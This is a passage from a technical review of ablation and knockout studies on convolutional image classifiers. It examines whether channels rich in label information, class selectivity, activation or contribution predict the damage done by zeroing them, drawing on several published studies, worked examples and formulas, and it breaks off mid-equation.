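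The transplants therefore don't count for or against the claim that high-information channels are necessary in their own network. They do limit the claim in the paper's conclusion that specialist channels are "reproducible across runs". The layer-wide pattern of concentration may recur in every run, but the transplants provide no evidence that the same individual channels do.

### Overlapping and non-overlapping sets

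Issitt and colleagues also built two kinds of channel sets with the same information mass. One was the smallest set of non-overlapping channels that reached the target mass, and the other reached it with channels that carry overlapping information. At low mass, the overlapping sets buffered disruption well, but they became harmful once the knockout had removed a large fraction of the most informative channels. The main text gives neither the accuracies nor the method for measuring overlap.

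This could happen, for example, in a layer of 20 channels that all have the same amount of label information, so each has 5% of the mass. Suppose ten of them are copies of one another, and each of the other ten carries information that no other channel does. Removing four copies takes away 20% of the mass, but the network may lose very little accuracy because six copies remain. If four of the unique channels are removed instead, the same mass is lost, but the remaining channels can't replace the information those four carried.

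Removing all ten copies takes away 50% of the mass and leaves no channel that carries their information. The copies also contribute to later layers in the same pattern, so their missing contributions add up instead of partly cancelling. Removing an overlapping set can therefore be nearly harmless when the set is small but very harmful when it includes the last copies.

This example depends on overlap between the removed channels and the surviving ones. Overlap among the removed channels isn't enough to make removal harmless. If a layer contains only three copies of a channel and a knockout removes all three, the removed channels overlap completely, but no copy survives. Measuring overlap only within the removed set would not distinguish this case from one in which copies survive.

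The comparison is evidence against any simple rule that channels with more label information are more necessary. Removing sets with equal information mass did different amounts of damage, so something besides mass affects the result, and overlap between channels is the obvious candidate. When the removed set was small, the network could apparently do without some of its informative channels.

Issitt and colleagues interpret the change as evidence that early layers contain highly overlapping features and later layers contain specialised ones that cannot replace each other. But a change that depends on how much one removes isn't by itself evidence about depth, since the ten copies in the example produce the same change and all sit in one layer. Supporting the claim would require separate results for early and late layers, which the main text does not give. Non-overlapping sets may also contain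 fewer channels than overlapping sets of the same mass, so the number of channels could account for part of the difference.

### What else could explain the damage

The January study defines a set of channels as functionally necessary if removing it lowers accuracy, so even a random set whose removal lowers accuracy by half a point counts. The interesting claim is therefore that the top-ranked sets are more necessary than others because they carry label information. The knockouts support the claim that these sets are more necessary, but whether label information is the reason depends on whether the top-ranked channels differ from the controls in other ways.

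The controls almost certainly include silent channels, which are zero for every image. A silent channel has no label information, so it ranks at the bottom, and zeroing it changes nothing. If 100 channels in a 512-channel layer are silent, zeroing up to 100 bottom-ranked channels as a control can't change the network's output, and about a fifth of the channels in a typical random control are silent too. The main text doesn't give the number of silent channels in the networks. Excluding them from the controls would be a simple improvement.

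Active channels can also differ in their activation levels and outgoing weights, which the ranking ignores. Zeroing one channel can therefore change later layers much more than zeroing another with the same label information.

A better control would match the channels' contributions to the next layer, which combine activation and outgoing weight. Matching activation alone would not be enough. In a ReLU network without normalisation, one can multiply a filter's weights and bias by 10 and divide the next layer's weights on that channel by 10. The network's outputs and the channel's label information stay the same, but zeroing the channel now changes the activations ten times as much.

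The January knockouts don't show whether label information predicts the damage among channels with similar contributions, as it should if it explains which channels are necessary. Matching channels by contribution would test this. But if the question is whether informative channels tend to be necessary, there is a fair objection to matching. Training tends to put large weights on channels that help to classify images, so a large contribution may be how a network comes to depend on an informative channel. Matching would then remove part of the effect that Issitt and colleagues want to measure.

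The knockouts also remove whole groups, so they can't show that a typical high-information channel is necessary. If removing 36 channels lowers accuracy by 20 points, one channel might cause nearly all of the drop, each might contribute a little, or none might matter until its duplicates are gone. Zeroing the channels cumulatively in rank order, and recording accuracy after each, would show where accuracy falls. Zeroing each channel alone would show whether any one is necessary when the rest remain.

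### One set of images, ten easy classes

Issitt and colleagues estimated label information on the validation images and seem to have measured the damage on the same images. They also used validation accuracy to decide when to lower the learning rate and when to stop training. Imagenette has only training and validation images, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Imagenette*. A channel that happened to match the labels unusually well on the validation images would rank too high, and zeroing it would do more damage there than on new images.

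This problem is probably minor for the overall knockouts. With 3,925 images, 20 bins and ten classes, chance makes the estimates for uninformative channels vary by only about 0.002 nats around their bias, which is small compared with a channel that carries 0.2 nats. Ranka and Chopra's effect halved when they separated selection from testing, but they had only 35 images. Using the same images for ranking and testing matters more for the smallest class-targeted effects, which are differences of 6 to 8 images. Ranking the channels on the training images, or on half of the validation images, would remove the problem without retraining.

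The choice of classes is a more serious concern. Hugging Face describes Imagenette's classes as easily classified, and a fish, a church and a golf ball differ in colour, texture and shape. One channel that responds to a coarse feature can therefore separate several classes. When classes look alike, the network may have to combine many channels that each reveal little about the label, and ranking channels individually could miss the necessary ones.

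Easy classes could also make the network more robust. If the correct label usually scores far above the others, the network can lose some channels without changing its prediction, so the same knockouts might do more damage on a harder task. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger, or whether the gap between top-ranked and random channels would grow or shrink.

Issitt and colleagues restrict their conclusions to natural images under ImageNet-like conditions and leave the full ImageNet to future work. They also argue that the patterns they found come from the structure of the representations, not the size of the dataset. But Imagenette differs from ImageNet in both size and how similar its classes are, and the January study varies neither. A first test that needs little compute would be to use Imagewoof, another subset of ImageNet, whose ten classes are all dog breeds.

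## How averaging over layers and classes changes the answer

Issitt and colleagues ranked channels separately within each layer and reported their main knockouts as accuracy over all ten classes. Both choices affect the result. Label information predicted damage poorly when experimenters ranked units across a whole network, and small losses in overall accuracy sometimes hid large losses in single classes.

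### A negative result from 2018

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether a network depends most on the units that respond mainly to one class. Much earlier work had tried to explain networks by finding such units. They measured class selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}.$$

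Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes. In a convolutional network, a unit is a whole channel, and its activation is averaged over the channel's feature map. A channel that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The index is 0 if the average is the same for every class and 1 if the channel is active for only one class.

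The three networks were a small fully connected network for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues zeroed each unit in turn, without retraining, and measured how this affected the loss on test images. They then calculated the rank correlation between selectivity and damage, which is 1 if the two rankings of the units are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

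The correlation between a channel's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095 for the digits. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. In the ResNet-50, zeroing selective channels was no more harmful than zeroing others. Mutual information with the label was also generally a poor predictor of damage, although the CIFAR-10 network showed some relationship in its very early and very late layers.

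Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that explaining networks through such units could be misleading. The natural conclusion in 2018 was that a unit's selectivity and label information were poor guides to whether the network needs it.

Part of the result comes from the selectivity index itself, which ignores the size of the activation. A channel that averages 0.001 on dogs and 0 on everything else has the maximum selectivity of 1, but zeroing it would change almost nothing. The index can also rank channels differently than label information does. With ten equally common classes, a channel that is 1 for dogs and 0 otherwise has a selectivity of 1 and carries 0.325 nats of label information, while a channel that is 1 for five classes and 0 for the rest has a selectivity of only 0.38 but carries 0.693 nats. In the trained networks, batch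 normalisation lowered the channels' selectivity but raised their mutual information with the label.

These problems with the index can't explain why mutual information predicted damage poorly too.

The choice of replacement value might also matter. In the CIFAR-10 networks, replacing channels with their averages did more damage than zeroing them, even though zeroing always changes the activations by at least as much. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general. Zeroing did less damage in their ReLU networks trained with dropout, but with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), using the averages sometimes did less.

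### Ranking across the network and within a layer

In *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, a later version of their study, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) re-examined the negative result one layer at a time. They used five fully connected designs. One for MNIST and one for FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) each had two hidden layers of 100 units. A smaller FashionMNIST network had two hidden layers of 20 units, and two CIFAR-10 networks had four hidden layers of 250 to 1,000 units.

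They trained each design with ReLU units and with sigmoid units, and with several methods of preventing overfitting. For every setting, they trained 50 networks on digits or clothing, or 35 on CIFAR-10, from different random starting weights, so the results depend much less on one lucky or unlucky network.

They ranked the units by entropy, by label information and by Kullback–Leibler selectivity, which is the largest divergence for any one class. Then they zeroed units cumulatively from the bottom or the top of each ranking, and compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after zeroing the same number of random units. They zeroed units cumulatively rather than one at a time because duplicates can hide the effect of a single removal.

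Ranking all 200 hidden units of the digit networks together was uninformative or misleading. In ReLU networks trained with weight decay, removing the 101 units with the lowest entropy left accuracy within 0.2 points of random removal. In ReLU networks trained with dropout, it left accuracy 51.2 points below random removal. Units with low label information followed the same pattern, so the least informative units appeared to be the most important.

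This happened because units in the second hidden layer generally had higher entropy and more label information than units in the first. In the dropout networks, almost all of the lowest-ranked units were in the first layer. That layer has only 100 units, so removing the bottom 101 took out nearly all of it and left the second layer with almost no input from the image.

Ranking the units within the first hidden layer reversed the result. The table gives accuracy after removing 80 of its 100 units, in percentage points above or below random removal:

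| Networks | Ranking | Lowest 80 removed | Highest 80 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ReLU, dropout | Label information | +21.9 | −47.4 |
| Clothing, ReLU, weight decay | KL selectivity | +15.2 | −30.7 |
| Digits, sigmoid, weight decay | Label information | +10 | −11 |

(In the sigmoid networks, the removed units were fixed at their averages instead of zero.)

In the digit networks with dropout, the kind of ranking that had failed across the whole network now separated important units from unimportant ones. Removing the 80 most informative units left accuracy 69 points lower than removing the 80 least informative. Each of these removals also differed from random removal with a p-value of about 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the value the test gives when all 50 networks differ in the same direction.

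### How pooling two layers reverses a relationship

This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group disappears or changes direction when the groups are combined. Suppose a network has two layers with three units each, and we zero each unit alone:

| Unit | Layer | Label information (nats) | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.02 | 6 |
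| B | 1 | 0.04 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 0.06 | 12 |
| D | 2 | 0.20 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 0.30 | 3 |

Within each layer, disrupting the more informative unit always does more damage, so the rank correlation is 1. Across all six units, the correlation is −0.54. Layer 1 units individually carry little label information, but every unit in layer 2 depends on them. Disrupting a layer 2 unit removes more label information, but the other units in that layer can partly replace it.

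Covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise together, splits exactly into a part from within the layers and a part from between them. With $I$ for label information, $D$ for damage and $L$ for the layer,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(I,D)=\underbrace{\mathbb E\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(I,D\mid L)\bigr]}_{\text{within layers}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\mathbb E[I\mid L],\,\mathbb E[D\mid L]\bigr)}_{\text{between layers}}.$$

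In the example, the part within layers is +0.037 and the part between layers is −0.368, so the total is −0.331. The total is negative because the part between layers, which comes from differences between the layers' averages, is about ten times as large as the part within them.

Which comparison to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to delete the least important units anywhere in the network needs a ranking that works across layers, and label information is a bad choice for that. But comparing different layers is a misleading way to test whether label information makes a unit important, because depth affects both label information and damage. The January study avoided this problem in its main knockouts by ranking channels within each layer.

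Simpson's paradox probably doesn't fully explain the 2018 result. Morcos and colleagues also analysed each layer separately and found that most of the negative correlation between selectivity and damage came from the early layers, while the later layers showed no relationship. If combining the layers had been the only cause, the correlation would not have appeared within the early layers.

Other differences between the two studies could also matter. Morcos and colleagues removed one unit at a time when they tested selectivity and label information, so duplicates could have hidden the importance of informative units. Their convolutional networks also used batch normalisation. The rankings worked much less well in the fully connected digit networks that Amjad and colleagues trained with batch normalisation and dropout. In the first layer of those networks, removing the 80 most selective units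 lowered accuracy by only 13 points, and removing the 80 least selective had about the same effect as removing random ones.

### Where the within-layer ranking stopped working

Results for sigmoid units depended on whether their outputs were replaced with averages or zeros. With averages, label information predicted damage in the first layer of the weight-decay networks, though less strongly than with ReLU. With zeros, the results were weak and inconsistent. In the digit networks trained with dropout, removing the 80 first-layer units with the lowest entropy left accuracy 42.8 points lower than removing units at random, whereas a useful ranking would have left it higher.

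Amjad and colleagues suspect that their coarse binning is partly responsible. Another likely reason is that setting a sigmoid unit to 0 is like giving it a very strong negative input, since its output is 0.5 when its total input is zero. A sigmoid unit that stays near 0.98 on every image has no entropy when the threshold is 0.5, but zeroing it removes a large constant that the next layer was trained with. A ReLU unit with no entropy often outputs 0 on every image, in which case zeroing it does nothing.

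There were exceptions among ReLU networks too:

- In the second hidden layer of the digit networks, the ranking made little difference. Removing the 50 lowest-ranked units had almost no effect, and Amjad and colleagues think the layer contains many redundant units.
- In the small clothing network trained with dropout, removing the least selective units did more harm than random removal, and removing the most selective did less. With only 20 units in each layer, the network may need first-layer units that help with several classes.
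- In the first hidden layer of CIFAR-10 networks trained with weight decay, random removal did less harm than removing either the least or the most informative units, probably because of synergy.

The later CIFAR-10 layers fit the general pattern, but partly because many of their units were silent. In one network's third hidden layer, only about 70 of the 250 units were active. Removing those 70 reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 180 had almost no effect. Any ranking that puts silent units last would pass this test, even if it ordered the 70 active units at random. The January knockouts have the same weakness if their controls include silent channels.

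A unit with no measured information can also be active on every image. In the second hidden layer of the larger CIFAR-10 network, more than half of the 750 units had zero entropy, yet removing the lowest-ranked units still lowered accuracy. Amjad and colleagues infer that these units were always active. Their one-bit measurement missed any information in how strongly the units responded, and zeroing the units removed that information along with their constant level.

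All five designs were fully connected, and Amjad and colleagues leave convolutional networks to later work. They recommend measuring each channel as a whole rather than treating every position in its map as a separate unit, because neighbouring positions are highly correlated. The January study did this by averaging over the map.

### Small overall losses that hide large class losses

Combining classes can hide as much as combining layers. If every class has the same number of test images, the fall in overall accuracy is the average of the falls in each class:

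$$\Delta_{\text{overall}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k.$$

Removing a channel that one class depends on completely can lower overall accuracy by at most 10 percentage points with ten classes, 1 point with a hundred, and 0.1 points with a thousand, assuming accuracy on the other classes doesn't change.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) showed how large these hidden losses can be. The researchers trained AlexNet (an early convolutional network) and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then removed single channels without retraining and measured accuracy on 200 validation images per scene and 50 per ImageNet class.

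One channel in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on the scenes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. The overall drop is a net loss of about 146 correct classifications out of 73,000 images, and these two of the 365 classes account for about 76 of them, or roughly half.

Removing another channel, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on waterfall pictures by 50 points. In the fifth layer, removing a channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points for more than half of the channels, but never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

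Looking only at the worst-affected class somewhat exaggerates the damage. Suppose removing a channel changed whether the network was right on 16 of the 200 images in each class, with gains and losses equally likely. The net change in a class would typically be about 4 images, or 2 percentage points, but the largest fall among 365 classes would be about 6 points by chance alone.

Zhou and colleagues used a good control for the role of chance in picking the worst-affected class. They rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new direction was a mixture of all the channels, removed one direction at a time, and rotated back. They picked the worst-affected class for these directions too, so chance could inflate both results in the same way. Removing real channels did clearly more damage to the worst class than removing random directions, but the difference in overall accuracy was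 tiny. The classes that lost the most accuracy also matched the pictures that activated the removed channel most strongly. For example, removing a channel that responded to beds hurt accuracy on bedrooms.

More selective channels tended to do less damage to overall accuracy, in agreement with Morcos and colleagues, but more damage to their worst-affected class. The summed size of a filter's weights was associated with both kinds of damage.

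Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class would be most affected. They fitted a simple classifier to the channels of three AlexNets and tested it on two others trained from different starting weights. The classifier used a channel's selectivity for each of the 365 scenes and predicted the worst-affected scene correctly 38% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time, so selectivity helps predict which scene will be most affected, though most predictions are still wrong.

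Label information averages over classes, as overall accuracy does, so it behaves more like accuracy than like selectivity. A perfect bedroom detector has the maximum selectivity of 1, but it carries only 0.019 nats about 365 equally common labels, out of a possible 5.9. Even if the network could not recognise any bedrooms without it, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.27 percentage points. Class selectivity should therefore be a poor guide to overall damage, even when selective channels are indispensable for their own classes.

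### Groups of class-specific channels

Zhou and colleagues then removed several channels together, repeatedly choosing for each scene the channel whose removal lowered that scene's accuracy most. Removing five channels from AlexNet's fifth layer lowered a scene's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random channels made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues call the chosen channels the most informative, but they selected them by the drop in accuracy, not by any measure of information. The result shows that a few channels can be crucial to a class, but not that measuring label information would identify them.

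VGG-16 shows the same concentration. Amjad and colleagues cite *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020), in which removing four of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer lowered the detection rate for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. But in a network for handwritten digits, Meyes and colleagues found some units that mattered for most classes, some that mattered only for particular classes, and some that mattered for none.

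Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues published a more direct test in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (July 2026). The paper mainly describes a system for storing and searching descriptions of a network's parts, but one experiment checks whether the channels the system finds matter. They used a convolutional network with 224 filters, trained on CIFAR-10, and ranked each filter's associations with the ten classes by an entropy-based selectivity score. For each class, they zeroed the output of the eight top-ranked filters whose strongest association was with that class.

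Zeroing the class-specific filters lowered accuracy on images of the targeted class by 38.3 points, from 100% to 61.7%. Zeroing eight random filters lowered it by 3.6 points.

The starting accuracy is 100% because Chouman and colleagues tested only images that the intact network had classified correctly, so zeroing filters could only lower it. If the network normally recognised 80% of a class, losing 38.3% of those images would lower its accuracy on the whole class by about 31 points, or less if zeroing also corrected some mistakes. The random filters had the same starting point, so the large gap between them and the selected filters is still good evidence.

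The number of images used is less clear. The text gives 100 correctly classified images per class, while a table gives 1,000. CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class, so the table's figure would require the network to classify every one correctly. It is probably the total for all ten classes.

The result varied with both the class and the number of filters. The gap held up for nine classes, but for deer it was only 4.7 points. Only 24 filters were selective for deer, compared with 29 to 57 for each of the other classes. Averaged over all ten classes, the gap grew as follows:

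| Filters zeroed per class | Extra damage compared with random filters | Average added per filter since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.2 points | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 25.3 points | 7.1 points |
| 8 | 34.7 points | 3.1 points |

Removing the fourth and fifth filters added more damage per filter than removing the first three. If the ranking were right and removing each filter did a fixed amount of damage, the first three would have added the most. Overlap between filters could explain this, since the network may tolerate losing a few filters for a class while similar ones remain.

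This damage is much larger than in the January study, where removing the 6 to 8 channels most informative about a class lowered VGG-16's accuracy on that class by only 1.5 to 2%. Eight filters are 3.6% of the smaller network's 224, whereas seven channels are about 1.4% of one of VGG-16's widest layers, or 0.2% of all its convolutional channels. The smaller network probably also had fewer spare channels for each class. The two studies ranked channels differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether selectivity finds necessary channels better than label information does.

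The control may also mix layers. Chouman and colleagues matched the number of filters, but they do not say whether the random filters came from the same layers as the selected ones. Selectivity usually increases with depth, so the selected filters may have come mostly from the last layers. In the networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, zeroing early channels did more damage than zeroing late ones. If that also holds here, the true gap within a layer could be larger than 35 points, but confirming this would require a test within each layer.

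As in the January study, the measurements cover only the targeted class, so they don't show whether the filters also matter for the other nine.

### Why the network spreads or concentrates a class

Training partly determines how much a class depends on single channels. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with dropout on the fifth layer, switching off a random half of its channels for each batch of images. Removing any one channel from that layer then did much less damage to the worst-affected class. The network had spread the information about each class over more channels, but its accuracy was 2% lower. Single channels in the fourth layer, which had no dropout, became more important to particular classes.

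A channel can therefore be crucial for recognizing bedrooms in one trained network, while another network of the same design has no such channel. Knocking out channels in the first network would correctly show that it needs that channel, but not whether every accurate network needs one like it.

### Changing selectivity during training

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed that more general question for class selectivity. They added the channels' average selectivity, $\overline{SI}$, to the training loss:

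$$\text{loss}=\text{cross-entropy}-\alpha\,\overline{SI}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They averaged selectivity within each layer and then across layers, so that wide layers would not dominate. They left out the final layer because it has to be selective to predict a class. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

Penalising selectivity did surprisingly little harm (Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet):

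| Network | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | +2.0 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | None detectable |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 20-fold | About −2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | About −1 point |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest reward tested. The strongest reward lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 51.6% to about 25%.

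The penalty could in principle move selectivity from single channels into combinations of channels. For example, two channels might each respond to many classes while the difference between them responds only to dogs. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted sum of channels with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not all moved into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, though, the maximum hardly changed. Those layers are close to the output, where the network has to separate the classes.

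A knockout tests whether a trained network depends on a channel, while penalising selectivity during training tests whether a network can be accurate with less selective channels. Suppose the later layers of an ordinary network rely on a single strongly selective dog channel, so that zeroing it would make the network fail on dogs. A network trained with the penalty might spread the same evidence over twenty weakly selective channels and recognise dogs just as well. The first network would then need its selective channel, even though the task can be learned without one that selective.

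The two tests can also disagree in the other direction, because when selective channels have duplicates, each one can look unnecessary even if selectivity matters. Leavitt and Morcos give this as a reason to change selectivity during training instead of removing single units afterwards.

Their results apply to selectivity and don't settle whether channels with high label information are necessary. Suppose a channel's average activation is 1.0 for the first of ten classes, 1.1 for the second, and so on up to 1.9. Its selectivity is only 0.15, low enough to remain under a strong selectivity penalty. But if its activation varies very little within each class, the channel identifies the class exactly and carries the full 2.303 nats of label information. A network with low selectivity could therefore have highly informative channels, and the frozen network could still depend on them.

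## Do activity, contribution or replaceable peers predict the damage better?

A channel's label information doesn't measure how active the channel is, how strongly later layers respond to it, or whether the rest of the layer carries the same signal. Researchers have based an alternative predictor of damage on each of these properties.

The small networks computed by hand earlier show what each predictor can and can't detect. In the table, contribution is the channel's activation times its effect on the logit, measured on images where the channel is active. Peer R² is the share of the channel's variance that a weighted sum of the layer's other channels can reproduce.

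| Channel | Label information | Average activation | Size of contribution | Peer R² | Accuracy before and after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pair, readout −0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 100% → 100% |
| Identical pair, readout −1.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 100% → 50% |
| Either XOR channel | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 100% → 50% |
| $C_3$, ignored | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.64 | 90% → 90% |
| $C_1$ beside $C_3$ | 0.368 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 | 90% → 50% |
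| $C_4$, constant | 0 | 5 | 5 | undefined | 100% → 50% |

Average activation separates only the constant channel from the others. Contribution is zero for the ignored channel and positive for every necessary channel, but it is also positive for a redundant duplicate. Peer R² is 1 for that duplicate, but also 1 when the readout needs both copies. All four predictors together can't distinguish the first two rows.

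### Selective units that are also active

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network needs the units that linear probes rely on. They used AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet. For each class and layer, they measured each unit's selectivity (its average activation on the class minus its average on other classes) and magnitude (its average activation over all images). They split the layer's units into quarters by selectivity, then split each quarter into four equal groups by magnitude, for 16 groups in all.

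They then fitted a linear probe to each group. Separately, they zeroed each group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 labels. They did this for 50 classes in AlexNet, with 50 images per class, and for eight classes in the other networks.

The probes did best on groups of units that responded either more strongly or more weakly to the class than to other images. Zeroing the units that responded more weakly had no effect on recognising the class. Their activity is probably already near zero on images of the class, so zeroing them changes little there, even though their low activity is informative about the class.

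The damage was greatest for the group that was both most selective for the class and most active, often by a wide margin over neighbouring groups. This held in all four networks on average across layers. Other groups also mattered in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, and in MobileNetV2 highly active groups mattered consistently. The groups that probes decoded well therefore only partly overlapped with those the networks needed. Hayne and colleagues call the relationship weak, but they present it as coloured grids and give no correlation in the main text.

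The size of the effect varied between classes. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, zeroing the most selective and active group lowered the correct label's rank by nearly 300 places for bookcases. For juncos, a kind of small bird, the fall did not exceed 60 places in any layer. These numbers don't convert into accuracy, because a fall from first place to second makes a right answer wrong but a fall from 400th to 700th leaves the answer wrong, as it was before. A few very large falls can also dominate an average over 50 images.

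Activity would predict damage from zeroing because setting a more active unit to zero changes it more. In an earlier example, the dense channel moved by 4.03 when zeroed but only by 0.50 under mean ablation. Hayne and colleagues used only zeroing, so their result may partly reflect the choice of replacement value. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would show how much of the effect of activity remains.

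Hayne and colleagues' measure of selectivity depends partly on activity, because it is a difference and not a ratio. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 elsewhere scores 2, while a unit that averages 0.001 on dogs and 0 elsewhere scores 0.001. The index that Morcos and colleagues used gives these units 0.5 and 1, which reverses their order. This may be part of why selectivity looked useless in the 2018 study. Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies averaged strong and weak effects together by ignoring magnitude, and in some cases by pooling layers.

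Hayne and colleagues did not test mutual information, which they list as a limitation, so their study doesn't show that activity predicts damage better than label information does. They also don't specify in the main text whether a unit in a convolutional layer is a whole channel or a single position in its map.

### How much a channel adds to the score

Neither activity nor label information depends on the weights that come after the channel. Contribution does. The simplest version multiplies a channel's activation $h_j$ by the gradient, which is how fast the output score $y$ changes as the activation changes:

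$$\text{contribution}_j = h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}.$$

For the channels that feed the final classifier of a ResNet, this is exactly the effect of a knockout on the score. Zeroing a channel that contributes 0.5 to the dog score, for example, lowers that score by 0.5. In earlier layers the formula is only an approximation, because the gradient can change as the activation falls towards zero.

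Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, used a more careful version called Integrated Gradients. It changes a baseline image into the real one in small steps and adds up each channel's contribution over those steps. The contributions of all the channels in a layer then sum to the total change in the score.

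This property is convenient, but it can make an important channel's contribution zero. In the XOR network, the logit is −0.5 when both channels are 0 and when both are 1. With a baseline of two zeros, the two contributions to an image with both channels at 1 must therefore sum to zero, and by symmetry each is zero. Yet zeroing either channel on that image would change the answer.

Melander and colleagues calculated how much each channel in a ResNet-50 contributed to the top-scoring label, for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each image's contributions as a sum of a few recurring patterns, which they call modes. For each class, they found the mode most strongly correlated with images of that class and removed the channels with the largest weights in it. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on activations.

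Channels chosen by contribution disabled a class with fewer removals than channels chosen by activation. Plotted curves show this difference, but the main text doesn't give the number of removals saved. Removing 2% of a layer's channels greatly reduced accuracy on the black widow spider class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that could recognise the target class and little else, so the selected sets came close to being sufficient as well as necessary.

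They also measured what each removal did to a randomly chosen other class. General damage to the network can't fully explain the effect on black widows, because it would affect other classes too. Issitt and colleagues did not include this check in their class-targeted knockouts.

In an additional experiment on ViT-B, a vision transformer, modes built from activations matched the classes more closely than modes built from contributions in two of the three kinds of component examined. Removing components chosen by contribution still did more class-specific damage. In the deeper half of the network, removing the token features chosen by activation even harmed other classes more than the target class. Activations therefore matched the labels better but were worse for choosing what to remove, although this was a transformer and the effects were weaker than in the ResNet-50.

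Contribution's advantage over activation at this task is unsurprising, because contribution approximates how a knockout will change the score, and its gradient accounts for the later layers. The approximation could still have failed, since removing many channels at once takes the network far from the point where the gradient was measured. Melander and colleagues compared contribution only with activation, so the result doesn't show that label information is a poor predictor. They also seem to have used images from the same validation set to find the modes and test the removals, which could make both methods look better than they are.

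### Task relevance and replaceability as two axes

Even when a channel makes a large contribution, other channels might be able to do the same job. Safaai and colleagues built their study around this possibility, using five networks each of ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, all trained on CIFAR-100. They describe every channel on a target axis and a local axis.

The main measure on the target axis is task information, the Gaussian estimate of how much a channel's average activation reveals about the margin. The local axis ignores the task. One of its measures is input capture, which is high when the filter's weights produce a lot of variance from the filter's inputs. The other is peer overlap, the average information that the channel shares with each of the other channels in its layer, by the same Gaussian formula:

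$$\bar R_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\Bigl[-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho_{ij}^2)\Bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the number of channels and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between channels $i$ and $j$, with every position in every image as a data point. A channel with high input capture and low peer overlap should be hard to replace.

An average over peers can hide how well they substitute for a channel. Suppose a channel has ten peers. If one has a correlation of 0.95 with it and the rest have none, the peer overlap is 0.12. If all ten have a correlation of 0.3 with it and none with one another, the overlap is 0.05. Yet in both cases a weighted sum of the peers explains 90% of the channel's variance.

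Safaai and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest set of peers, up to a limit of ten, that explains at least 95% as much of a channel's variance as all the peers together. In layers near the input, one peer was enough for 28–48% of channels. In the deepest layers, 67–78% of channels reached the limit. They interpret the result near the input as near-duplication, but the 95% threshold is relative to what all the peers explain together. If all the peers together explain only 10% of a channel's variance, a single peer that explains 9.5% is enough.

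This pattern partly supports the claim by Issitt and colleagues that early features overlap, while later ones are specialised and not interchangeable. Deep channels rarely had a single substitute, but ten or more peers together may still reproduce one, so a specialised channel can be replaceable.

The rank correlation between input capture and task information falls during training. At random initialisation, it was 0.71 for ResNet-18 and 0.72 for VGG-16. By the end of training, it had fallen to 0.22 and 0.02 in those runs. Across the main set of trained networks, it averaged 0.012 within layers.

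A simplified model with Gaussian inputs and linear filters shows how this can happen. Let $w$ be a filter's weights, $\Sigma$ the covariance of its inputs, $c$ the covariance between those inputs and the margin, $s$ the variance that the filter produces and $\sigma_0^2$ the assumed noise variance. The two scores rise fastest in the directions

$$\frac{\partial I_X}{\partial w}\propto\Sigma w,\qquad \frac{\partial I_T}{\partial w}\propto c-\frac{w^\top c}{\sigma_0^2+s}\,\Sigma w,$$

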